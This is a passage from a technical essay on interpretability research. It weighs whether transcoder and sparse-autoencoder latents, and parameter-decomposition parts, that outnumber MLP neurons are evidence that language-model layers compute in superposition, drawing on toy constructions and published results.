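Parts therefore don't outnumber neurons overall, even counting those in the attention matrices. In layer 1, 386 of the 848 parts are in the attention matrices and the other 462 are in the two MLP matrices. In layers 0 and 3, the MLP's input matrix could have more parts than the MLP has neurons only if it held more than four-fifths of the layer's parts.

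The model could still compute in superposition with fewer parts than neurons, because a part isn't the same as a function. In the layer whose fourteen neurons make all 28 ANDs of eight inputs readable, the input matrix splits exactly into eight parts, one per input, and only the parts for the active inputs are needed. Counting parts would give 8, fewer than the 14 neurons, although the layer computes 28 functions.

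Finding more parts than neurons would not prove superposition either. The 50-neuron ReLU networks have 100 inputs, so their input matrices could split into 100 parts. This is true even of the network whose advantage over the naive solution came from an unintended term in its targets.

A part of an MLP input matrix is a pattern of weights over all 3,072 neurons, so it can use many neurons and share them with other parts. The clearest evidence of sharing, however, comes from attention. In layer 1, every part of the matrices that determine where a head attends has weight in several of the six heads. Removing the interaction between one pair of these parts eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The computation is therefore spread over several heads, but this doesn't establish that there are more computations than heads.

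The limit set in advance on the number of parts doesn't seem to determine how many are used. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts remained in use each time, using a slightly different counting method. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents whenever more were available.

But other features of the method can make the count too low. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 circuits in superposition, where groups of eight circuits share the same input or output neurons. The weights of each group add up to another rank-one matrix, so the main penalty does not favor separating the circuits, and the method could find eight parts instead of 64. An additional penalty on parts that are needed often is meant to prevent this. Even with that penalty, some parts of the language model seemed to combine two unrelated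 computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

The requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination may also count against decompositions that involve superposition. Circuits that share neurons interfere slightly even when they are inactive. These errors are usually small and partly cancel, but an adversary can remove exactly the parts whose errors were cancelling the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues know of a toy case in which requiring complete robustness to such removals would rule out a decomposition they consider correct.

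The language model's decomposition is far from completely robust. A search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence from the original model's output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Even without this search, keeping only the needed parts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The 9,972 parts therefore describe the model only approximately, and they may not capture some of what it computes.

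To count functions, researchers would have to work out how the parts combine inside each neuron's nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of this, which suggests that the combinations may be simpler than in the worst case.

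## Transcoders with more latents than the MLP has neurons

A transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer with a much wider layer in which only a few units, called latents, are active at once. This lets researchers study the layer without untangling what happens inside each neuron. Many latents respond to properties that people can recognise, and recent transcoders often have ten or more latents for every neuron in the layer they replace. Researchers sometimes take this as a sign that the original layer computes in superposition.

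### How a transcoder works

Others had proposed the idea before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it its first thorough test. Their transcoder takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  output = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The language model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the transcoder to minimise

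‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the error in reproducing the MLP's output. The second penalises activation, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Many later transcoders instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Either way, the error depends only on the sum of the latents' contributions, so training never compares an individual latent with anything inside the MLP.

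A transcoder trained on the layer whose fourteen neurons make all 28 ANDs of eight inputs readable could learn 28 latents, one for each pair of inputs. The latent for A and B would compute ReLU(A + B − 1), and its decoder vector would be the sum of the output weight vectors of the three neurons connected to both A and B. When A and B are on, those three neurons each output 1, and the single latent reproduces their combined output exactly. The same holds for every other pair. A transcoder limited to one active latent at a time needs all 28, since the layer has 28 different outputs to reproduce.

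With three inputs on, such as A, C and E, the match is no longer exact. Three latents are active, and all of them include the neuron ACEG, so the transcoder gives that neuron an output of 3 instead of 2. Its outputs for the other six active neurons are correct.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form as a transcoder, but it is trained to reproduce the same activations it takes in, such as the MLP's output. Its latents may describe what the output contains, but they don't explain much about how the layer computed it from its input. If an SAE finds more latents than the activations have dimensions, that is at most evidence of representation in superposition.

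The transcoder has the harder task, because it isn't given its target as input and has to approximate a nonlinear map. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained both on their sparse model, the transcoder did better on every metric, at every sparsity level and with every sparsity method they tried.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. When one latent feeds a later one directly, its contribution is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what a latent in layer 8 of GPT2-small does without reading the texts that activate it. It received input from latents for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, so they guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations. They then checked the texts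 and confirmed the guess, finding examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### Replacing one layer

Researchers measure how well a transcoder imitates an MLP layer by running the language model with the transcoder in place of the MLP and recording how much the loss rises. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. With the same number of active latents, the transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

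They also inspected 50 random latents from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input, without knowing which latents came from which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. Of these, 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. Most of the recognisable transcoder latents therefore depend on several words, although earlier layers may have already combined some of the information from those words.

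Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder's latents with MLP neurons on one task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small has to complete the year with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 plays a large part in this. They ranked that layer's neurons and the transcoder's latents by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, then kept only the top k neurons or latents. For k below 24, the latents preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even without this latent, the transcoder did not fully match the original layer.

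Sparsity limits how well a plain transcoder can imitate an MLP. With k latents active, a small change in the input can change the output in at most k directions, whereas a dense MLP may have hundreds or thousands of active neurons. To relax this limit, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear map from the input straight to the output:

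output = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec.

They call this a skip transcoder. The table gives the increase in the model's loss when it uses each method's output instead of the MLP's:

| Model | Latents | Active per token | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
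| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | not given | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | not given | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | not given | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder has the smallest increase in every row. The plain transcoder does worse with 64 active latents than with 32, the opposite of what we'd expect, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may not be reliable.

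These increases may look small because the model doesn't depend much on any one MLP layer, so the loss with the transcoder should be compared with the loss when the layer does nothing useful. Dunefsky and colleagues measured that second loss by replacing the MLP's output with its average, but Paulo and colleagues don't report a similar figure.

The linear map also affects how many functions are counted. Without it, a transcoder has to use latents to approximate the nearly linear part of the MLP, for example by computing x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Those latents would add to the count even though that part needs no nonlinearity.

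### Replacing every layer

Errors can accumulate when transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, because earlier errors alter the inputs to later transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the largest published effort, used cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku at Anthropic. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. This saves latents when a model repeats or amplifies the same signal over several layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version needed latents only in the first layer.

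| Model | Latents in all layers together | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The reconstruction error is the squared error in the MLP outputs, normalised and averaged over layers. When the 10-million-latent transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match should be better on ordinary text.

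They also compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, setting weakly active neurons to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did better on every metric they used, but that result depends on how the neurons are treated. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a few active neurons followed by a trained linear map preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

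### How many latents for each neuron

Several groups have released transcoders for every layer of an open model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained them for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a set for Qwen-3 models with 163,840 latents per layer. The table compares such counts with the number of neurons in one MLP layer, which comes from each model's published architecture:

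| Model and source | Neurons per layer | Latents per layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues | 3,072 | at least 21,047 | at least 6.9 |
| Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues | 3,072 | 32,768 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Paulo and colleagues | 8,192 | 131,072 | 16 |
| Qwen-3 4B, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | 9,728 | 163,840 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M, McDougall and colleagues | 2,048 | 262,144 | 128 |
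| Gemma 3 4B, McDougall and colleagues | 10,240 | 262,144 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, McDougall and colleagues | 21,504 | 262,144 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 10,240 | 1,048,576 | 102 |

The GPT2-small figure is a minimum, based on the highest latent number that Dunefsky and colleagues mention.

The experimenter chooses the number of latents before training the transcoder, so the ratio of latents to neurons is not by itself a measurement of the model. McDougall and colleagues also released a narrower set of transcoders with 16,384 latents per layer, which is fewer than the number of neurons in each MLP of the 27-billion-parameter model.

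The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated neurons, which apply a nonlinearity to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another. A gated neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different input directions produce each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, which halves the ratio of latents to neurons for these models. For Gemma 3 4B, with 262,144 latents, the halved ratio is 12.8. A linear readout still gets only one function from each neuron, so the rank limit stays the same.

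The cross-layer transcoders don't belong in this table, because their latents write to several layers and their published counts are totals. Anthropic hasn't published the number of neurons in either the 18-layer research model or Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-3 offers a rough comparison. The research model's transcoder has 10 million latents, an average of about 590,000 for each of the 17 layers with an MLP. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons per layer and is presumably much larger than the research model, so the research model's ratio of latents to neurons is probably well above 12. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 30 million latents, about six times the total number of neurons in GPT-3.

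### What changes as transcoders get wider

Wider transcoders reproduce the model better. Ameisen and colleagues trained a range of sizes starting at 300,000 latents. As the number of latents grew, the error fell in both the 18-layer model and Haiku. The number of latents active per token stayed about the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. The latents also scored better on automated measures of how easy they are to interpret. The larger transcoders were trained for longer, though, so width may not explain all of the improvement.

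Other measures improved less. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how much of the influence on a prediction they could trace through latents back to the prompt, rather than to the transcoder's reconstruction errors. This share grew with the number of latents, but with diminishing returns.

They also tested whether the replacement responds to changes in the same way as the original model. They corrected the transcoder's errors on a given prompt, made the same change inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity fell over further layers, and the largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones. A wider transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's outputs more accurately without computing them in a way that is closer to the original model's.

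Some of the additional latents result from feature splitting, in which a wider transcoder uses several latents for a property that a narrower one represents with a single latent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent was active on only some. The latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. Each one may still have its own meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next.

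Other latents pick out properties that no single neuron isolates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* searches for a latent and a neuron that detect each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the phrase, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. The chosen neurons still distinguished the phrases from other text with a mean AUC of 0.988, so they carried the information but responded more strongly to something else. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that the sum of three neurons was much more specific to "social security" than any one of them.

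The same study gives the best evidence on how many latents recur when training on a given layer is repeated. The researchers trained transcoders of five widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 latents active per token, and repeated each run from a different random starting point. They counted a latent as recurring if a single latent in the other run had encoder and decoder vectors that each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

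| Latents | Recurring latents | Share of all latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. At the largest width, the 22,000 recurring latents are about twice the layer's 10,240 neurons, but only 7% more than the 20,480 units we get by counting each gated neuron twice. The other million or so latents depend on the starting point, so we can't treat their number as a property of the layer. They may still be meaningful, since a layer might have several equally good descriptions.

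### A circuit for adding two numbers

Addition gives a clear example of latents that combine earlier latents nonlinearly. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they could plot exactly which sums activate each latent.

One path in the model finds the last digit of the answer, while parallel paths estimate its size. In the last-digit path, some latents respond when a number ends in 6 and others when a number ends in 9. These activate what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table latents, which respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup-table latents activate latents for sums that end in 5. The model combines this last digit with an estimate that the sum is about 92 to get 95.

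The lookup step is necessary because no latent can recognise every sum ending in 5 directly from the two digits. Such a latent would have to respond to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 but not to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which is the XOR pattern, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two digits' signals can produce it. A lookup-table latent instead computes an AND, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9". A later latent can then add up the ANDs for all the digit pairs whose sum ends in 5.

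To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of related latents inside the original model by setting each activation to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 also suppressed the lookup-table latents and the latents for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the exact digits don't always follow this simple rule. When the researchers suppressed the lookup-table latents, the model spread its answer over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the latents for the approximate size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate of the sum but not the last-digit path.

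These interventions are good evidence that Haiku finds the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, but weaker evidence for each individual connection. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed, which almost guarantees that the direct effect of one latent on the next will match the prediction. The informative results are the effects further along, on the latents for the sum and on the answer. Reversing a latent's activation is also a larger change than switching it off, and the researchers often needed changes of this size to alter the output.

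The circuit doesn't show a shortage of neurons either. There are only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, and one layer of even the smallest Gemma 3 model has 2,048 neurons. Haiku could have a separate neuron for each pair, and a transcoder would still find the same lookup-table latents.

### From latents to computation in superposition

Suppose thousands of latents reproduce a layer that has fewer neurons. If the latents are also sparse and respond to distinct properties, and changing them changes the model's behaviour as predicted, it is natural to treat each latent as a function that the layer computes. There are then more functions than neurons, so the layer must share neurons among functions, which means it computes in superposition. This reasoning gives the right answer for the fourteen-neuron layer with 28 latents.

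For language models, the evidence for these premises is uneven. The latents are sparse and outnumber the neurons because the experimenter designed the transcoder that way. Replacing one layer with its transcoder raises the loss by only about 1%, but replacing all the layers changes many predictions. In the broadest causal test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the traced computations for 20 prompts, one latent at a time. The predicted and actual effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports the claim that many latents have real effects, but those latents were spread across many layers, and nobody has tested more latents in one layer than that layer has neurons.

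Even with such a test, the inference would hold only if the latents corresponded to separate nonlinear functions in the original layer. Some latents may instead be copies of single neurons or pieces of one broader function.

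## Whether many latents mean many computed functions

A large number of latents implies computation in superposition only if five things are true:

1. The transcoder reproduces what the layer does.
2. Its latents are distinct, so no two describe the same function.
3. The latents match functions that the network uses.
4. Those functions are nonlinear in the layer's input.
5. They outnumber the layer's neurons.

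Researchers can always meet the last condition by training a wide transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, used eight latents per neuron in all three of their models. The inference therefore depends on the other four conditions, and a transcoder can score well on the usual measures even when some of them are false.

Much of the evidence comes from SAEs. A problem with SAEs is a reason to check transcoders too, but the numbers don't carry over.

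### Twelve latents for a layer that only copies

Suppose a layer's inputs are points (x, y) spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the layer copies them to its output. Two neurons, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(y + 1), are enough because their inputs are never negative. Subtracting 1 from each neuron's output gives back x and y, so the layer computes no nonlinear function on these inputs.

Now train a transcoder on this layer with twelve latents, only one of which can be active at a time. A good solution points the latents in directions 30 degrees apart. Each input activates the nearest latent, which outputs its own direction, scaled by its dot product with the input. If the input is at an angle φ from that direction, the squared error is sin²φ. Since φ is never more than 15 degrees, the error averages 0.0225, compared with a total variance of 1. With n latents, the unexplained share is

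½ · (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)),

or roughly 3.3/n².

| Latents | Latents per neuron | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 81.8% |
| 12 | 6 | 97.7% |
| 24 | 12 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 99.97% |

By the usual standards, these latents look like separate functions. Each is active on a small part of the data and has its own meaning. If the positions on the circle stood for months, we could label the twelve latents January to December, and deleting one would remove the output for that month. A wider transcoder always fits better, because any arc can be halved. The large number of latents comes from the limit on how many can be active at once. If two could be active, four latents would reproduce the circle exactly.

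Language models contain circles like this. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder vectors and looked at what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week or the months of the year lie in order around a circle. They attribute the large number of latents to the same trade-off. A couple of latents could span the plane, but they would have to be active together, so the sparsity penalty favors many latents that each cover a small part.

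Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use circular representations to add days and months. A dozen month latents may therefore describe only two coordinates that the model uses in its computation.

Transcoders may do the same with other curves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined latents in Gemma 3 4B that fire at particular character positions in a line of text. In one layer, two latents matched the same neuron about equally well but peaked at slightly different positions. The researchers suggest that some latents that differ between training runs may each cover part of a continuous curve.

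### What a good fit leaves open

Transcoders raise a language model's loss much more when they replace every MLP layer at once. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) measured this in a version of Pythia-410M trained on cell biology. The loss was 2.48 with the original MLPs, 4.63 with transcoders in their place, and 12.67 with neither, so the transcoders recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLPs provide. The model was specialised, and the transcoders had only two latents per neuron.

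How well transcoders fit also varies between models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that in Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than equally sparse SAEs trained on the MLP's output, but Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good in older models.

The part that the transcoder doesn't explain could contain many functions. Rare features contribute little variance, so a transcoder can miss thousands of them and still have a low average error. When the fit is imperfect, the number of latents can therefore be lower than the number of functions as well as higher.

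A better fit wouldn't settle the matter, because a dictionary can fit well with the wrong latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training four types of SAE on artificial data. The data had 3,200 known features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

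When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of the three recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, every type explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

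This is a hard test, with 32 features per dimension, and the best transcoders leave less variance unexplained. But it shows that neither a reasonable fit nor the right number of latents guarantees the right latents.

Transcoders can also go wrong in ways that depend on the data. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports from Anthropic, describes a toy problem with absolute values and repeated data in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the layer's. Repetition could cause this difference. Suppose a layer computes the absolute values of ten inputs, and one particular vector with ten nonzero entries appears often. A transcoder with one latent per absolute value needs ten active latents to reproduce the layer's output on that vector. A single latent that detects the vector can output all ten values, so adding it lowers the sparsity penalty. That latent corresponds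 to a memorised example rather than to any function the layer computes.

Cross-layer transcoders can also assign a computation to the wrong layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a Boolean toy model that they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. Some of the latents that read from one layer would then compute functions that the network doesn't compute until later.

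### Splits and copies

Several latents can represent a single property, as in a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder trained on this layer had two latents that fire only on "red". The best combinations of four neurons matched the two latents' decoder vectors with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, and used mostly the same neurons.

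This looks like neuron sharing, since several neurons with broader or mixed meanings together produce something more specific. But both latents fire on the same word at the same time, so counting them as two functions would probably be a mistake.

Not every latent splits as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured the share of an SAE's latents that have a match in every larger SAE tested. The share was 59% for a dictionary of 512 latents, 73% for 4,096 and 48% for 32,768. A latent without a match may have split, or it may have been specific to the smaller dictionary.

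Other latents are copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors closely match one neuron's input and output weights. In 13 released transcoders, each two-thirds of the way through its model, copies accounted for 38% to 83% of all latent activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each matched neuron had 2.5 copies on average, usually including one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs.

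Latents that copy a single neuron correspond most clearly to something in the layer, but they can't be evidence that the layer computes more functions than it has neurons. That evidence has to come from latents that match no single neuron.

### How many latents recur

If a latent describes a function of the layer, we'd expect to find it again when we retrain the SAE from a different random start. Most latents in small SAEs do reappear, but the share falls as SAEs get larger. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 latents five times, and on average 93% of the latents matched between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that 92% matched with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found only 5% for SAEs with 262,144 latents trained on an MLP's output. The studies used different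 models and matching rules, so only the general trend is comparable.

For transcoders, the same study allows us to separate recurring latents into those that copy a neuron and those that don't. All the figures are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons:

| Transcoder | Latents | Recurring | Recurring copies of neurons | Other recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,768 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
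| TopK | 262,144 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| TopK | 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,144 | 67,000 | about 13,000 | about 54,000 |

The JumpReLU transcoder gives each latent its own learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of the largest activations. The last two figures in its row follow from the reported overlap between recurring latents and copies.

With TopK, even a million latents give only slightly more recurring non-copies than the layer has neurons, but with JumpReLU there are five times as many recurring non-copies as neurons. The researchers don't explain this difference. The JumpReLU result is the strongest sign in these data that the layer computes many functions beyond those of single neurons, but the count depends so much on the training method that we can't treat it as a measurement of the layer.

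Recurrence isn't sufficient anyway, as the circle shows. Two runs could place their twelve directions at different angles, but every latent in one run would still be within 15 degrees of a latent in the other. Their cosine similarity would be at least 0.96, far above the study's threshold of 0.7. All twelve latents would recur even though the layer computes no nonlinear function.

A latent that fails to recur across runs may still be meaningful. More training can make latents more stable, at least in SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 15% of the labelled latents were stable across runs after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. The TopK transcoders in the table were trained on about 490 million tokens, and the wider ones had less data per latent.

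Different runs may also represent the same structure with different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAE latents that rarely recur individually are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. If the circle were a high-dimensional sphere, two runs would cover the same sphere with latents that rarely aligned. The layer's structure would then be stable, but the number of latents would still be weak evidence of how many functions the layer computes.

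### Random directions and random networks

A latent can also look meaningful when its direction is largely random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with restrictions on the decoder vectors. In one version, the vectors stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

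The version with limited movement explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. When a probe had to detect a concept from a single latent, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. On a test of whether editing latents changes one fact about a city without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

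The results show that these tests can't distinguish fully trained directions from partly random ones, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With fixed decoders, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62.

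Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a related pattern. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, the encoder vectors of latents that didn't copy neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. The encoder vectors of latents that did copy neurons kept almost none of their starting direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, the encoder vectors of most active latents had moved far from their starting values, whether or not the latents copied neurons.

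The same researchers then initialized the encoder vectors at the neurons' input directions instead of at random. After training, 92% of the latents had an encoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% after a random start. The new transcoders also reached the same loss sooner. Very different sets of latents can therefore reproduce the layer about equally well, which seriously weakens the case for treating any one set as a list of the layer's functions.

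*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with trained and randomised weights, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which marked words had activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and randomised weights. When each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

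One reason is that a randomised network can still preserve information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. High interpretability scores therefore don't show that a network has learned a function.

Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Borobia and colleagues compared the interference in the best linear readout of each SAE's decoder vectors with the interference floor for those vectors. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model were within 0.7% of the floor in all ten layers tested. Across 40 released decoder matrices from trained models, the interference exceeded the floor by 0.6% to 20%. Training on language therefore affects the dictionary, but this excess measures how unevenly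 the vectors share the space, not how many functions a layer computes.

### Changing the latents

Interventions can show that a latent is involved in a model's computation. In the tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the latents for a final digit changed the answer to a sum in roughly the expected way. Suppressing latents unconnected to the computation would be unlikely to have that effect.

But a successful intervention doesn't show that a latent is a separate function. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had identified 28 important neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the latents that copy those neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents had strong effects. This intervention confirmed functions that single neurons already compute. The editing scores of the restricted SAEs are another reason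 for caution. A comparison with a partly random dictionary would make any intervention more convincing.

The same study also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the two matrices of responses was about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The latents that copy neurons scored the same on their own, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05. The researchers take this as evidence that the remaining latents don't reflect what the MLP does.

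However, computation in superposition would also lower this score. In the fourteen-neuron layer that computes 28 ANDs, three neurons are active when only A and B are on, and each also responds to changes in two inputs that are off. The transcoder's latent for A and B responds only to A and B. If the neurons' output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity is 0.71, even though the latent reproduces the layer's output exactly. If each neuron reads from K inputs instead of four, the similarity is √(2/K), which is 0.05 when K is 800. We'd therefore expect the low score both if the latents are arbitrary and if they correctly describe functions that share neurons.

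### Removing the linear part

The skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem with the copied circle because their linear map reproduces that layer exactly without the latents.

A linear map doesn't help when a layer computes a few nonlinear functions that vary continuously. Suppose the layer doubles the angle of each point on the circle. The new coordinates are two functions, (x + y)(x − y) and 2xy, so two neurons can compute them if each multiplies two weighted sums of x and y. In the gated MLPs of recent language models, strongly active neurons come close to multiplying in this way.

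Linear maps of x and y explain none of the variance in this layer's output, so the latents have to explain all of it. With one latent active at a time, 24 latents explain about 98%. That is twelve latents per neuron, as in many released transcoders, but the layer has only two neurons and computes two functions.

### A stricter count

A stricter count could include only latents that a linear map of the layer's input can't predict and whose removal changes the model's behaviour. The first condition would exclude latents that merely pass on a linear feature.

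The rule needs to change, though, because all twelve latents on the copied circle would pass it. Each is active only on its own arc, and the best linear function of x and y explains 18% of its variance. Removing its contribution would also affect any behaviour that depends on that part of the circle. The nonlinearity that the rule detects comes from the transcoder switching latents on and off, not from the layer, which is linear.

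The solution is to fit two linear readouts of each latent, one from the original layer's neurons and one from the layer's input, and to count the latent only if the neuron readout is clearly more accurate on new text. On the copied circle, the neurons contain only x and y, so the two readouts are equally accurate and the count is zero. In the layer that doubles the angle, a readout from the two neurons explains only about 9% of the variance of each of the 24 latents, so none of them would count as a function that the layer makes readable. In the fourteen-neuron layer, with at most two inputs on, the neurons give more accurate readouts than the inputs do, so all 28 latents would count.

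The counting argument that limits readable XORs also applies here. Linear readouts from 10,240 neurons can explain, on average, at most 4% of the variance of 262,144 uncorrelated latents, even if the layer computes in superposition. A test based on squared error would therefore reject most latents in such a layer. It would be better to measure error separately on inputs where the latent is on, where it is off, and where only some of the features it combines are present.

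The remaining steps deal with the other conditions:

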